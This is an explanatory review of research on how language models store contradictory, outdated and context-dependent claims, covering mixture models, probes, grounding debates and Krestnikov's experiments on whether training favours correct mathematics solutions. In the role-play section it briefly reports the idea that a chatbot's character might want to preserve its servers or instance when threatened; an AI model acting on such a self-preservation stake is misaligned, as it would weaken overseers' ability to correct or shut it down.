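# How large language models represent contradictory and context-dependent claims from training text

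## How text-trained models take in claims

Large language models learn to produce text from very large collections of writing, much of it from the web. The people who wrote that text disagree with one another. Some were wrong, some were writing fiction, and some made claims that were true at the time but are now out of date. Researchers working on contradictory and context-dependent claims study whether a model links a claim to the people, times and conditions for which the claim holds, and what the model stores when its sources cannot all be right.

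### Tokens, training and memory

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Formally, a language model is just the distribution of the next token given all the earlier ones, written as p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) in *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022).

In pretraining, the first stage of learning, the training program takes a passage from the corpus, compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that follows, and adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make that token slightly more probable. Finetuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of text, usually to give the model a particular skill or manner.

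Parametric memory is whatever the model can recall from its weights rather than from the prompt, the text it receives when someone uses it. Hidden states are the intermediate vectors, or long lists of numbers, that each layer of the network computes for each token. The final layer computes the next-token probabilities from these vectors.

Pretraining scores a model on how well it predicts text, not on whether the text is true. A model scores well if it predicts "nine planets" in a schoolbook from 1990 and "eight planets" in one from 2015. In principle, a model can therefore improve its score by identifying what kind of text it is processing, but whether models do this has to be tested empirically.

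### Five reasons why texts disagree

Contradictory claims are claims that cannot all be true of the same thing under the same conditions. Many clashes in a corpus only look like that. Liu and Roth (2025), in *Conflicts in Texts*, give the example of George Washington, whom one page describes as the first American president and another as a jazz trombonist born in 1907. There are two men, and both pages are right. Where the clash does concern one subject, it can still have quite different causes:

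- Error against fact. One page gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, another gives Canberra, and the first is simply wrong.
- Honest dispute. Informed people can differ over whether fasting benefits patients with diabetes.
- An outdated claim. A count of the countries that recognise same-sex marriage may have been right on the day of writing, and a later page has a higher number.
- Fiction. In Conan Doyle's stories Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street. A history of London has no such resident.
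- A claim true only under a stated condition. Water boils at 100 °C at sea-level pressure and at a lower temperature on a mountain. Writers often leave the condition out because their readers know it.

A careful reader discards a claim only if it is an error. In the other cases, the reader keeps the claim and notes who holds it, when it was accepted, which story it belongs to, or what condition it depends on. These cases are not sharply separated, and the wording of a claim may not show which one applies. "Pluto is a planet" was standard until the International Astronomical Union redefined the word in 2006, so the sentence looks outdated. But some planetary scientists reject the new definition, so the claim is also disputed, and it is conditionally true when they state the definition they are using.

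The fasting and marriage questions come from *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), which sorts the web pages returned for a search query into five categories. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) gives the counts for the 458 queries in that dataset. The pages agree for 161 queries. For 115 they give complementary answers, which can all be correct, often because the query was vague. Another 115 involve conflicting opinions or research results, 62 involve outdated information, and only 5 involve misinformation. So for 177 of the 297 queries with differing answers (about 60%), each answer is right on some reading of the question or was right at some date.

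That count doesn't measure training text, because search engines filter what they return. Its five instances of misinformation are also too few to support any rate. Liu and Roth also report an earlier count that suggests real contradiction is more common: Google returned conflicting evidence for 25% of unambiguous factual questions.

Other schemes classify conflicts differently. *ConflictBank* (2024) lists three causes: misinformation, change over time, and words with several meanings. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) lists six types, including differences in perspective and in granularity, where one text is only more precise than another. None of these schemes has a category for fiction, although pretraining corpora contain many documents that aren't presented as information. This is presumably because the schemes were developed for question answering,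 where every document is presented that way.

### Three places where a conflict can sit

Researchers use the term knowledge conflict for a separate matter, which is where the disagreement is when the model answers. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) restates the usual division into conflicts within the model's memory, between its memory and the prompt, and within the prompt.

The leadership of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, can illustrate all three kinds of conflict. Matt Garman became its chief executive in June 2024. A model that learned mostly from older text will tend to name Andy Jassy, a former chief executive, so if a user pastes in a news item about Garman, the model's memory conflicts with the prompt. If the user pastes in two articles that name different men, the conflict is within the prompt. If the training corpus had plenty of both kinds of article, the conflict is within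 memory, and the model may name Jassy or Garman depending on how the question is worded.

Conflict within memory is the type most relevant to this report, and researchers have studied it least. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) traces it mainly to conflicting training data and counts only two notable earlier studies of it, compared with a large literature on conflicts between memory and the prompt. One reason is probably that experimenters can control the prompt by writing it, but both sides of a conflict within memory are somewhere in the weights. Differing answers are also weak evidence of such a conflict on their own, because many systems choose each token partly at random.

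### A mixture of sources

How can one set of weights hold incompatible claims at all? The simplest account treats the corpus as a mixture. Suppose that every text comes from some source s, which might be an author, a period or a genre. Then

P(answer | text) = Σₛ P(s | text) × P(answer | text, s)

where "text" is everything on the page so far. The first factor is the probability that this text comes from source s. The second is the probability that source s would continue with the answer in question. The sum runs over all sources.

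*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses a formula of the same form as the one above to explain how a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. In place of sources, the formula has "latent concepts", hidden properties of a whole document that shape what comes next in it. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) instead sums over the belief states of the speakers who wrote the corpus.

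The number of planets makes a convenient example. All the figures in it are invented. Let the text be "The number of planets in the solar system is". Older texts have a weight of 0.6 and continue with "nine" with probability 0.9. Newer texts have a weight of 0.4 and continue with "nine" with probability 0.05, because a few authors still repeat the old count. The probability of "nine" is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.54 + 0.02 = 0.56

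Now put "In 2010" at the front. Few texts from before 2006 would open that way, and the weights move to 0.05 for older texts and 0.95 for newer ones:

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.045 + 0.0475 ≈ 0.09

The cue changes only the weights on the two groups of texts, not the answer found in each. By Bayes' rule, the new odds of newer to older texts are the old odds multiplied by how many times as common the cue is in newer texts as in older ones. Here the odds go from 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, to 0.95/0.05, or 19, so the example assumes that "In 2010" is 28.5 times as common in newer texts. "In 1995" would be much weaker evidence for the older texts, since people who write in 2020 also write about 1995.

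The effects of independent cues on the odds multiply, so two cues that are each five times as common in newer texts would shift the odds towards a newer text by a factor of 25. Xie and colleagues prove a general version of this for an idealised corpus. As a prompt gains more examples, the weight of every wrong concept shrinks towards zero, provided that the concepts differ enough in the text they generate.

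The model's own output also becomes part of the text it predicts from. Once it has answered "nine" to the bare question, the weight of the older texts rises from 0.6 to 0.54/0.56, about 0.96, and the next sentence about Pluto will probably call it a planet. Andreas gives the example of a model that happens to produce the claim that rutabagas are sentient. The model must then predict what else someone who believed this would write, even though it began with no commitment on the matter.

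A probability of 0.56 is therefore hard to interpret, because it can come from two groups of texts whose authors are nearly certain of opposite answers, or from one group whose authors are unsure. The weights depend on how much text each source contributed and how well the cues fit it, not on who is right, so a common mistake can outweigh a rare correction.

Real models follow the formula only roughly. A predictor that followed it exactly would give the same probabilities regardless of the order of interchangeable examples in a prompt, but *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) points out that shuffling them can change a pretrained model's probabilities. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites earlier tests on synthetic and toy tasks in which models violated the martingale property, which is roughly the rule that a forecaster should not expect its forecast to drift.

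These failures show that the formula is not an exact description, but it may still be a good first approximation. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a Bayesian model can help to explain a system that only approximates it, because the departures show what needs another explanation. The approximation can be close when the training data fall into clean families, unlike web text. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on unlabeled synthetic sequences from three such families. After four tokens, the models' prediction loss was within about 0.005 bits of the ideal mixture predictor's.

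### What "represent" can mean

A model can give "nine" a probability of 0.56 without containing anything that corresponds to older and newer texts, since its weights may hold only an averaged frequency. The probability alone therefore does not show that the model represents the sources or the claim about planets. The word "represent" has at least three senses in this literature.

In the weakest sense, a model represents a claim if it tends to give that claim as an answer. Researchers test this by asking the question in many wordings and counting the replies. This report uses "belief" as a working label for cases where the model also reasons from the claim and defends it when challenged, without implying anything about experience. But behaviour does not reveal what produces it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, imagines a driver who has to collect her children from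 school by a route she has never taken. She could get there by using a map, by trying every street, or by following a habit of turning right that happens to work in that town.

"Represent" can also mean that hidden states contain a readable pattern. To find one, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes hidden states as input and predicts some property of the text, such as whether it dates from before 2006. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the hidden states carry information about that property or something correlated with it. Truth directions, directions in hidden-state space along which true and false statements separate, are one such finding. A probe's failure is less conclusive, as Yetman notes, because the information may be present in a form too complicated for that probe to detect.

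A network can carry information that does not affect its output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) constructs a tiny network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. One hidden unit holds i + j, another holds i + j + k, and a third holds k. The output depends only on the unit with the full sum. A probe recovers i + j perfectly from the first unit, but changing that unit would not change the output.

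The most demanding sense requires an internal state that causes the answer. Evidence for this has to come from intervention, in which the experimenter keeps the prompt fixed, alters the hidden state, and checks whether the answer changes as the state's supposed content predicts. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) holds that claims about how a network processes information need this kind of test. Yetman's definition of representation includes a causal condition. An internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. Yetman offers these conditions as jointly sufficient and leaves open whether each is necessary.

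A toy experiment by Andreas provides all these kinds of evidence for a single network. It uses an imaginary encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. One type believes a set of propositions A, another believes a different set B, and the third accepts everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one author and no label identifying the author's type. The network is an LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. Andreas trained it on 10,000 of these articles, each containing ten propositions.

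Of the articles that the trained network then generated, 31% fitted an A author, 33% a B author, and 36% only an author who accepts everything, which is close to the split among the original authors. A linear probe on the hidden state at the fifth token identified the author type of new articles with 98% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing. When Andreas set the network's initial hidden state to the average for A articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. This shows that the state can steer the output, but does not quite show that the network relies on it in ordinary use. The authors in this world also only list propositions, and Andreas notes that real models infer their authors' states less cleanly.

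## Do models trained on text lack situated context?

In Andreas's toy encyclopedia, a network recovered each author's type from a list of propositions. Real authors address someone at a particular time and place, for some purpose, and what they claim can depend on all of this. A web page records only part of this context. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, among others, doubt that a system trained on such pages can infer what the writers meant.

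Applied to texts that disagree, the doubt leads to this argument:

1. What a statement claims depends partly on the situation in which someone makes it.
2. Recorded text leaves out most of that situation.
3. A learner that receives only text cannot restore what the text leaves out.
4. The learner will therefore treat conflicting statements as rivals, even when they answer different questions.

### The same words, different claims

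Indexicals are the clearest support for the idea that claims depend on situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* (2001) describes them as expressions whose reference shifts from context to context, such as "I", "here" and "today". The philosopher David Kaplan distinguished two kinds of meaning in these words. A word's character is its fixed linguistic meaning, a rule that determines what the word refers to in any given context. For "I", the rule picks out the speaker. A word's content is what it refers to on a particular occasion.

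In *On the Logic of Demonstratives*, Kaplan gives the example "I was insulted yesterday". When Kaplan says it on 21 April 1973, its content is roughly that of "David Kaplan is insulted on April 20, 1973". The content is different when someone else says it, or when Kaplan says it a week later. Kaplan's point is that a change of speaker or date can change what the sentence claims, as well as whether it is true.

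"I am here now" is an extreme case. It is true almost whenever anyone says it, because speakers are always where they are when they speak. But the claim it makes on a given occasion, such as that Ana is in Lima on 3 May, could easily have been false. A corpus might contain a million copies of the sentence, nearly all true and nearly all making different claims, and a learner that kept only the words could not tell from them where anyone was.

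"The president is Barack Obama" also depends on context, although it contains no pronoun. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Demonstratives and Indexicals* lists verb tenses as candidate indexicals. If they are indexicals, "is" refers to the time of writing. The sentence also doesn't name the country. In December 2012, an American could write it while a French journalist wrote "The president is François Hollande", and both would be right. Without their dates and places, the two sentences appear to contradict each other.

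### The case that context cannot be recovered

According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) defines meaning as the relation between linguistic expressions and the intentions that people use them to communicate. The training data contain only the expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that a model cannot learn meaning from the data.

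In their best-known illustration, two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals. It then cuts the cable and answers each castaway in the other's place. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail once a castaway asked a question about unfamiliar objects, such as how to build a coconut catapult.

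Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reply that language models often gave plausible answers to such questions even then, so in their retelling the castaways might never notice the switch. The intuition remains that the signals mean nothing to the octopus and that the castaways supply all the meaning. Bender and Koller also wrote that a model's use of language "will eventually diverge" from that of someone with real communicative intentions. No number of good answers can refute this prediction, because "eventually" sets no deadline.

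The octopus thought experiment is weaker evidence that models trained on text lack context than that they lack meaning. Suppose one castaway keeps reporting rain while the other reports sunshine. Even without knowing what rain is, an octopus that notices which end of the cable each message comes from can learn that these reports are compatible and predict each castaway's next message accordingly.

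Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem (1990) raises a related difficulty. If a learner who knows no language has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, every definition leads to more Chinese characters and never to the things they stand for. Harnad was criticising AI programs built from hand-written symbols and rules, and he hoped that neural networks connected to senses would be part of the solution. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the problem returns for language models, with vectors in place of symbols. But a dictionary is a poor stand-in for a pretraining corpus when the issue is context, because dictionary entries rarely have a speaker or an occasion, while letters, news reports and arguments do.

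### A proof about context and its assumptions

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalised part of this debate mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They write ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of an expression e in a context κ, the surrounding text. The learner can check whether two expressions have the same value in a given context by consulting an oracle, an idealised source of answers. The oracle stands in for lines such as "assert x == 3", which programmers write in tests and which usually hold.

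The learner has to build a representation of each expression. A second program then receives two of these representations and a context. Without access to the oracle, it has to decide whether the two expressions have the same value in that context. The learner succeeds only if the second program is right in every context.

Merrill and colleagues first prove that this is possible when every expression has the same value wherever it can occur. To represent an expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and stops at the first one the oracle marks as equal to it. That string's position in the order is the representation, so "2+6" and "8" get the same one.

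When values vary with context, the task can become impossible. Merrill and colleagues use a family of short programs, each defining a function, leq(), that checks whether n < M. Each program states its own n. M is the same in all of them, but the learner doesn't know its value, which could be any whole number or infinity.

Suppose M is infinite and the learner asks whether leq() equals True when n is 3, 10 and 500. The oracle answers yes each time. It would give the same answers if M were 501, so the learner ends up with the same representations in both cases. But when n is 501, leq() is true if M is infinite and false if M is 501, and one set of representations cannot give both answers. For any finite list of questions, a value of M just above the largest n asked about causes the same failure.

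The result depends heavily on its assumptions. The oracle is perfect, which makes the learner's task easier than learning from any real corpus. But a single error counts as failure and n has no upper limit, which makes the task harder. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has a maximum, a learner can find M by binary search, with a number of questions that grows only as log n. For n up to a million, that is about 20 questions. Their contexts also consist only of text, not the outside world. They state that they prove nothing about natural language, though they expect a similar limit to apply there.

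The proof also doesn't involve lost context. Every program states its n, but the learner lacks M, which is a fact about the whole language. A closer parallel is a reader who has to say when the number of planets will change, using only dated astronomy books up to 2005 that all list nine. This is a limit on extrapolation, and a human with the same books would face it too.

In the section on understanding in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts, Icard and colleagues thought it far from obvious that models trained on text could ever achieve understanding, but they knew of no definitive reason why such models could not.

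### What text preserves of its situation

How much context a text loses depends partly on the expressions it uses. Schlenker (2010), in *Indexicals*, points out that interpreting "I", "here" and "now" requires knowing only who is talking to whom, where and when. Demonstratives such as "that" also require knowing what the speaker intended to refer to. A newspaper's byline and dateline often provide enough information to interpret "I" and "now". A transcript of someone saying "put that over there" leaves every reader without the speaker's pointing gesture.

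Writers can also state the context, as Kaplan's paraphrase does by giving a name and a date. Anyone could use that sentence at any time to make the same claim. People who write for strangers have to do some of this because their readers can't see the writer's surroundings. But writers tend to leave out whatever their contemporaries take for granted, which often includes the year.

Even knowing the date of a text is sometimes not enough to tell what "now" refers to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Indexicals* gives the example "Washington now needed to get across the Delaware River", where "now" does not include the moment of writing. A reader has to recognise the sentence as historical narration, but the past tense and the name Washington make that easy. Recorded text does leave out part of its situation, but for many kinds of writing it is too strong to say that it leaves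 out most of it.

The main dispute is over whether a learner can recover the context that text leaves out. Andreas models text as produced by a person with beliefs B and desires D, who forms an intention I to communicate something and then produces an utterance U. The corpus contains only U, but B, D and I all affect the wording of U, so a language model that encodes information about them can predict U better.

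In the planets example from the previous section, which uses invented figures, a model that cannot distinguish older texts from newer ones has about 0.99 bits of uncertainty about whether the answer will be "nine". A model that always correctly identifies the period has about 0.40 bits on average. Inferring the period therefore reduces uncertainty by an average of about 0.59 bits each time the sentence appears, and training adjusts the weights to achieve reductions of this kind. If texts from both periods would use exactly the same words, inferring the date would not improve the prediction, so training would not encourage it.

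Andreas reviews early evidence that networks encode parts of a writer's situation. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained an LSTM on 82 million Amazon product reviews. Reviewers contradict one another about whether a product is good, but each review is mostly coherent. The network never received the star ratings, yet the value of a single neuron predicted with 92% accuracy whether a rating was high or low. The researchers could make the network generate favourable or hostile reviews by fixing that neuron at one extreme or the other.

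In 2021, Li and colleagues tested whether models fill in details that a text leaves unstated. They used BART and T5, two early transformer models, on text adventure games and simple laboratory instructions. Linear probes recovered the states of objects with up to 97% accuracy, including states that the text implied but did not state. The researchers then edited the models' hidden states to encode that a beaker was empty, and the models never generated an instruction to pour it out.

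These results are evidence against the strong form of the premise, that nothing beyond the words is recoverable, but they don't show that models recover context in general. Whether a review is favourable or a beaker is full has an obvious effect on the next few words, and Andreas calls representations of such facts narrow slices that are useful for specific tasks. He also quotes a passage generated by a version of GPT-3, a model from 2020, that contradicts itself about the narrator's past. The narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before his or her mother died, but in the next sentence the mother always made it when the narrator was a child.

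A safer, weaker premise is therefore that a model can recover context only where different situations lead to different words. If writers in 2013 and 2023 would both have written "The president is visiting Berlin" with the same surrounding text, neither a model nor a historian could date the sentence from the text alone.

### Reference and context are separate problems

Coelho Mollo and Millière answer the octopus argument differently, by arguing that a model's internal states can refer to things in the world. They distinguish five senses of grounding in the literature: connections to the world, to sensory and motor representations, to other words, to an understanding shared by speakers, and to a store of facts. Only the first, which they call referential grounding, solves the problem Harnad raised, because the others connect one representation to another.

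Their argument has two parts, both taken from philosophical theories of how mental states come to be about things. A representation needs a causal link to what it represents, which can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they learned the word through a chain of testimony. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as one more link in that chain.

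The other requirement is a history of learning or selection that gives the representation a function, so that the representation can be wrong. Next-token prediction doesn't obviously provide this, because it measures success only against more text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback does provide it. In this kind of finetuning, people rank a model's answers by standards such as truthfulness. They are more tentative about models that have only been pretrained, and suggest that these may achieve reference in limited domains such as board games.

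One weakness is that the people who rank answers also work at a particular time and place, and can reward only what they take to be true. An answer about the current president may earn a high rank one year and be false the next. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that a representation can have the function of being accurate and still often be inaccurate. This would allow the model's representations to refer to things in the world despite such errors, but it doesn't help the model decide which year a question is about.

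The disagreement over grounding continues. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that grounding is an achievement of organisms, which encounter a world that matters to them. On this view, language coordinates with an organism's connection to the world but cannot create it. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a later blog post about their paper, note that language models have since become more multimodal and are more often part of systems that use tools. "A learner that receives only text" therefore describes current systems less accurately than it described GPT-3. By Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument, though, neither images nor a robot body would guarantee reference.

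Referring to something and tracking the context of contradictory claims about it are separate abilities. A model could refer to the French presidency but still confuse its holders because it ignored dates. The octopus could distinguish two castaways' weather reports without being able to refer to the weather.

### Lacking a situation of one's own

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) consider a chatbot whose weights were fixed before Argentina won the men's football World Cup in 2022. It cannot search the web or find out the date. When asked who the world champions are, it names France, the winners in 2018. Shanahan and colleagues describe the system as playing a helpful, knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018.

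A model can make this mistake even if it has an accurate record of who won in which year. It may answer correctly when asked who won in 2018, and may lack only the date of the conversation. A user can fix that by putting the date and a news report in the prompt. A model that had merged the claims of different years would also get dated questions wrong, and today's date would not help it much.

If a prompt explains that Ana said "I am here now" in Lima on 3 May, a model needs only the prompt and Kaplan's rules for "I", "here" and "now" to work out what she claimed. Text is good evidence for those rules because they stay the same across uses while the speakers and places vary.

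When a chatbot produces the sentence, what "I" refers to is much less clear. Shanahan and colleagues list several things that a chatbot's character might want to preserve if it seemed to be under threat: the servers it runs on, the process that serves all current users, or the instance in a single conversation. "I" could refer to any of these. What "here" refers to depends on which one is meant, and "now" requires a date that the weights cannot contain.

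The role-play account also explains why a model's answers may not reflect a stable choice among characters. Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions, in which the model is supposed to think of an object for a person to guess. If the person gives up, asks for the answer, and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. They suggest that a model similarly keeps a range of possible characters open, which each reply narrows.

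The role-play account mainly describes behaviour. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a model represents the characters internally. Andreas, by contrast, claims that models sometimes form approximate internal representations of a writer's beliefs and goals, and that these affect the output. Shanahan and colleagues also limit their discussion to models that have not been finetuned by reinforcement learning, and say that its effect on the role-play account is unclear. Developers now finetune chatbots heavily towards one character, so a current chatbot may have a more stable standpoint than they assumed.

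### Opposed predictions

To test the argument's conclusion, researchers need to define what it means for a model to treat two claims as rivals. A useful definition is that more training text for one claim makes the other less probable in every context. If a model treated the two answers in the planets example as rivals, adding schoolbooks from 1990 to its training text would make "eight" less probable even in a text clearly dated 2015. This definition is more useful than checking whether the model gives both answers some probability, because a model that tracks context perfectly would also do that when the prompt is ambiguous.

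With this definition, the two sides expect different results from several experiments:

| Experiment | If models cannot recover context | If models infer context |
|---|---|---|
| Train on two groups of authors who contradict each other and write in different styles | Answers follow each claim's overall share of the corpus | Answers follow the style of the prompt |
| Add many more documents by one group | The other group's claim becomes less probable everywhere | Prompts in the other group's style change little |
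| Remove the dates, names and stylistic differences before training | Answers stay much as they were | The model loses its ability to separate the groups |
| Teach a new claim in one group's style | The claim appears equally in answers to both styles | The claim appears mainly in answers to that style |
| Alter the hidden state that seems to encode the group | Answers show no consistent change | Answers shift to the other group's claims |

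Intermediate results are likely, because cues vary in strength. A model might easily separate British sources from American ones but fail to separate 2013 sources from 2014 ones. Researchers can check this by changing how reliably a cue appears with a claim and measuring how quickly the model's answers change in response.

Both sides predict outdated answers when someone asks who the president is without giving a date, and errors about changes after training, so observing either does little to distinguish them. Success with familiar cues is also ambiguous. A model that gives "eight" after "In 2010" may have inferred something about the period, or it may only have learned that those words often occur together. The experiment that teaches a model a new claim in one group's style is more informative, because the model has never encountered that claim with the group's other cues. If a prompt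 containing only those other cues still produces the new claim, the model must have linked the claim to something the group's texts have in common.

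## Models trained on corpora that contradict themselves

If nothing in a text shows which source it came from, a model cannot adjust the weights in the mixture formula. The formula then predicts that the model will give each of two contradictory answers a probability equal to how often it appears in the training text, relative to the other. A consistent departure from these proportions would mean that training itself favours certain answers, perhaps the correct ones. Researchers can check this by writing the corpus themselves, so that they know exactly how often each answer appears.

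In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The problems cover arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation, and the solutions are step-by-step derivations in English. The models have 3.5 million to 86 million parameters, and Krestnikov trained each size four times from different random starting points.

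The corpora differ in the kind of error they contain. For the random-error corpus, a program replaces a step with a plausible but wrong computation, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the coherent-error corpus, all wrong solutions to a given type of problem use the same incorrect rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c instead of ab + ac. In both corpora, right and wrong solutions are equally common and have the same format.

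### Why pair accuracy misleads

Researchers usually test models trained on contradictory text by measuring pair accuracy. They give the model a problem with two solutions, one right and one wrong, and count how often the model assigns the right one a higher probability per token. A score of 50% is neutral only if each problem has a single possible wrong solution.

In the random-error corpus, a problem has 12 possible wrong solutions on average. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are right, has no bias toward right ones, and hasn't memorized which error went with which problem. It assigns 50% of the probability to the right solution and spreads the other 50% over the 12 wrong ones, about 4.2% each. The right solution is then 12 times as probable as each wrong one, so the model's pair accuracy is 100%.

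Krestnikov's main measure, the aggregate share, removes this effect by adding up all the wrong solutions:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ))

The sum covers every wrong solution the error-writing program could produce for the problem. In the example, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5), or 50%, no matter how the model divides the second 0.5 among the wrong solutions. A share above 50% therefore indicates a preference for correct solutions.

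A share below 50% is harder to interpret, because a model that hasn't fully learned the mathematics gives some probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in its training text. To estimate how much, Krestnikov trained models on a related arithmetic corpus without errors, where the ideal share is 100%. The 86M model scored 99.7%, but the 3.5M model scored only 64.1%.

### Random errors and consistent errors

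Krestnikov measured the following averages on problems from the main training corpus:

| Parameters | Random errors, pair accuracy | Random errors, aggregate share | Coherent errors, aggregate share | Coherent errors, solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5M | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12M | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26M | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86M | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

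The 86M models give the correct solution 59.0% of the probability against random errors, nine points above neutral. Their pair accuracy is 87.4%, which suggests an effect about four times as large. The smaller models show no preference by the aggregate share, although their pair accuracy is already between 72% and 89%. The leak could be hiding a small preference in these models.

Krestnikov repeated the test on a second corpus, which spreads right and wrong solutions over different problems and uses a different program to write the errors. The share at 86M was 59.4%, very close to the first result. On this corpus the preference already appeared at 12M, where the share was 57.6%.

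The correct solution has no advantage over one that follows a coherent false rule, at any model size. Krestnikov attributes the shares below 50%, which range from 43.5% to 48.8%, to solution length rather than to a preference for the false rule. A solution's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so shorter solutions tend to be more probable, and the false ones are 0.58 tokens shorter on average. Comparing only solutions of equal length removes roughly half of the shortfall. Krestnikov draws no conclusion from the remainder, which is 0.7 points for the 86M model.

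Models trained with random errors also do better when they write out solutions themselves. At 86M, they solve 52.8% of new problems, compared with 35.5% for models trained with coherent errors. This gap doesn't show a preference either, because when the errors are split among many forms, the right answer can be the most probable single answer even with less than half the probability. None of the models solved a multi-step arithmetic problem by writing out the solution.

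Krestnikov also tried ordinary text, using 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. In the coherent version, a program changed names by a fixed scheme, so "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal numbers of true and altered paragraphs preferred the true version of a new paragraph in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs. Each paragraph has only one altered version here, so a model with no preference would score 50%, and pair accuracy is a fair test.

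In one exception, models favored correct solutions over a coherent wrong rule. The wrong solutions in this separate arithmetic corpus add the same constant to the result of the first multiplication and do everything after that correctly. The correct solution got 55.6% of the probability in the 86M model and 62.6% in the 3.5M model, and the correct and wrong solutions were almost the same length. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this exception, so it remains unclear which consistent errors a model will keep.

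Links to other knowledge may be part of the answer. When Krestnikov added steps that check a coherent error against another area of mathematics, pair accuracy in the 3.5M models rose from 47.2% to 70.9%. Many false claims in real text would fail similar checks. For example, a wrong date of death can conflict with letters the person wrote after that date. But Krestnikov didn't measure the aggregate share for this variant.

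### Errors that a model can predict

Random and coherent errors differ in how many forms they take and in how predictable they are. To study predictability alone, Krestnikov kept the same list of possible wrong solutions, about 17.5 per problem, and changed only the method of choosing one for the corpus. The models in this experiment were larger, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and used the design of Qwen3, a family of openly available language models. Krestnikov tested them on problems that were not in the training text.

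In the random condition, the program picks a wrong solution at random. In the learnable condition, the last digit of a number in the problem determines which of ten fixed amounts the program adds to the correct product. If that digit is 3, for example, the solution is always off by the same amount. A model can learn this rule and so predict the error.

At 474M, the correct solution's share was 54.9% against random errors and 43.4% against errors with a learnable selector. Selectors that depend on a sum of digits are harder to learn, and the share was 49.2% with two digits and 48.8% with three. The share was 54.8% with a selector that no model learned, which depends on all the numbers in the problem. The difference between random errors and the learnable selector was similar at 3.08B (56.6% and 43.7%), but each condition had only two training runs.

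The correct solution still gets 65.1% of the probability it shares with the wrong solution that the selector picks, so the 43.4% figure doesn't show that models came to prefer the false system. Combining the two averages, roughly 43% of the probability goes to the correct solution, a little under a quarter to that wrong solution, and about a third to the other wrong solutions. The model seems to have learned the selector only partly, and may just be less certain of the correct product.

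Krestnikov can't separate these explanations, because the saved results contain only ratios of probabilities and the models' weights no longer exist. The random and learnable corpora also contain different problems, so one may be easier to learn from than the other.

Network design may also matter. On new problems, models with the older GPT-2 design assigned less than half of the probability to the correct solution when it was compared with random errors, at every size up to 202M. At 413M, they averaged 51.2% across two training runs (52.3% and 50.1%), while a Qwen3-style model of nearly the same size reached 56.8%. The small preference for correct solutions is therefore not a general property of transformers above a certain size.

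### Claims that Krestnikov withdrew

The study's title refers to an explanation that the current version no longer presents as demonstrated. The explanation comes from the minimum description length principle, which ranks theories by the length of the theory plus the length of the data encoded using it. One short set of rules covers all the correct solutions. Random errors follow no rule, so a learner must memorise each one, but a coherent false rule can be as short as the true one. If training favours short descriptions, it should favour correct solutions over random errors, but not over coherent errors that are equally short to describe.

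In the March 2026 abstract, which some websites still carry, Krestnikov called this the Compression–Consistency Principle. Its main support was an experiment with several false rules. With one rule, accuracy was 47%, close to chance. Adding a second rule, which the program applied to randomly chosen problems, raised accuracy to 78%, and ten rules raised it to 88%. This looked like evidence that models reject falsehood once it stops being consistent.

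These figures are all pair accuracies, and each added rule gives the errors another form. Krestnikov later measured the aggregate share on such models and found 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten. The jump in pair accuracy came entirely from splitting the probability of errors among more forms.

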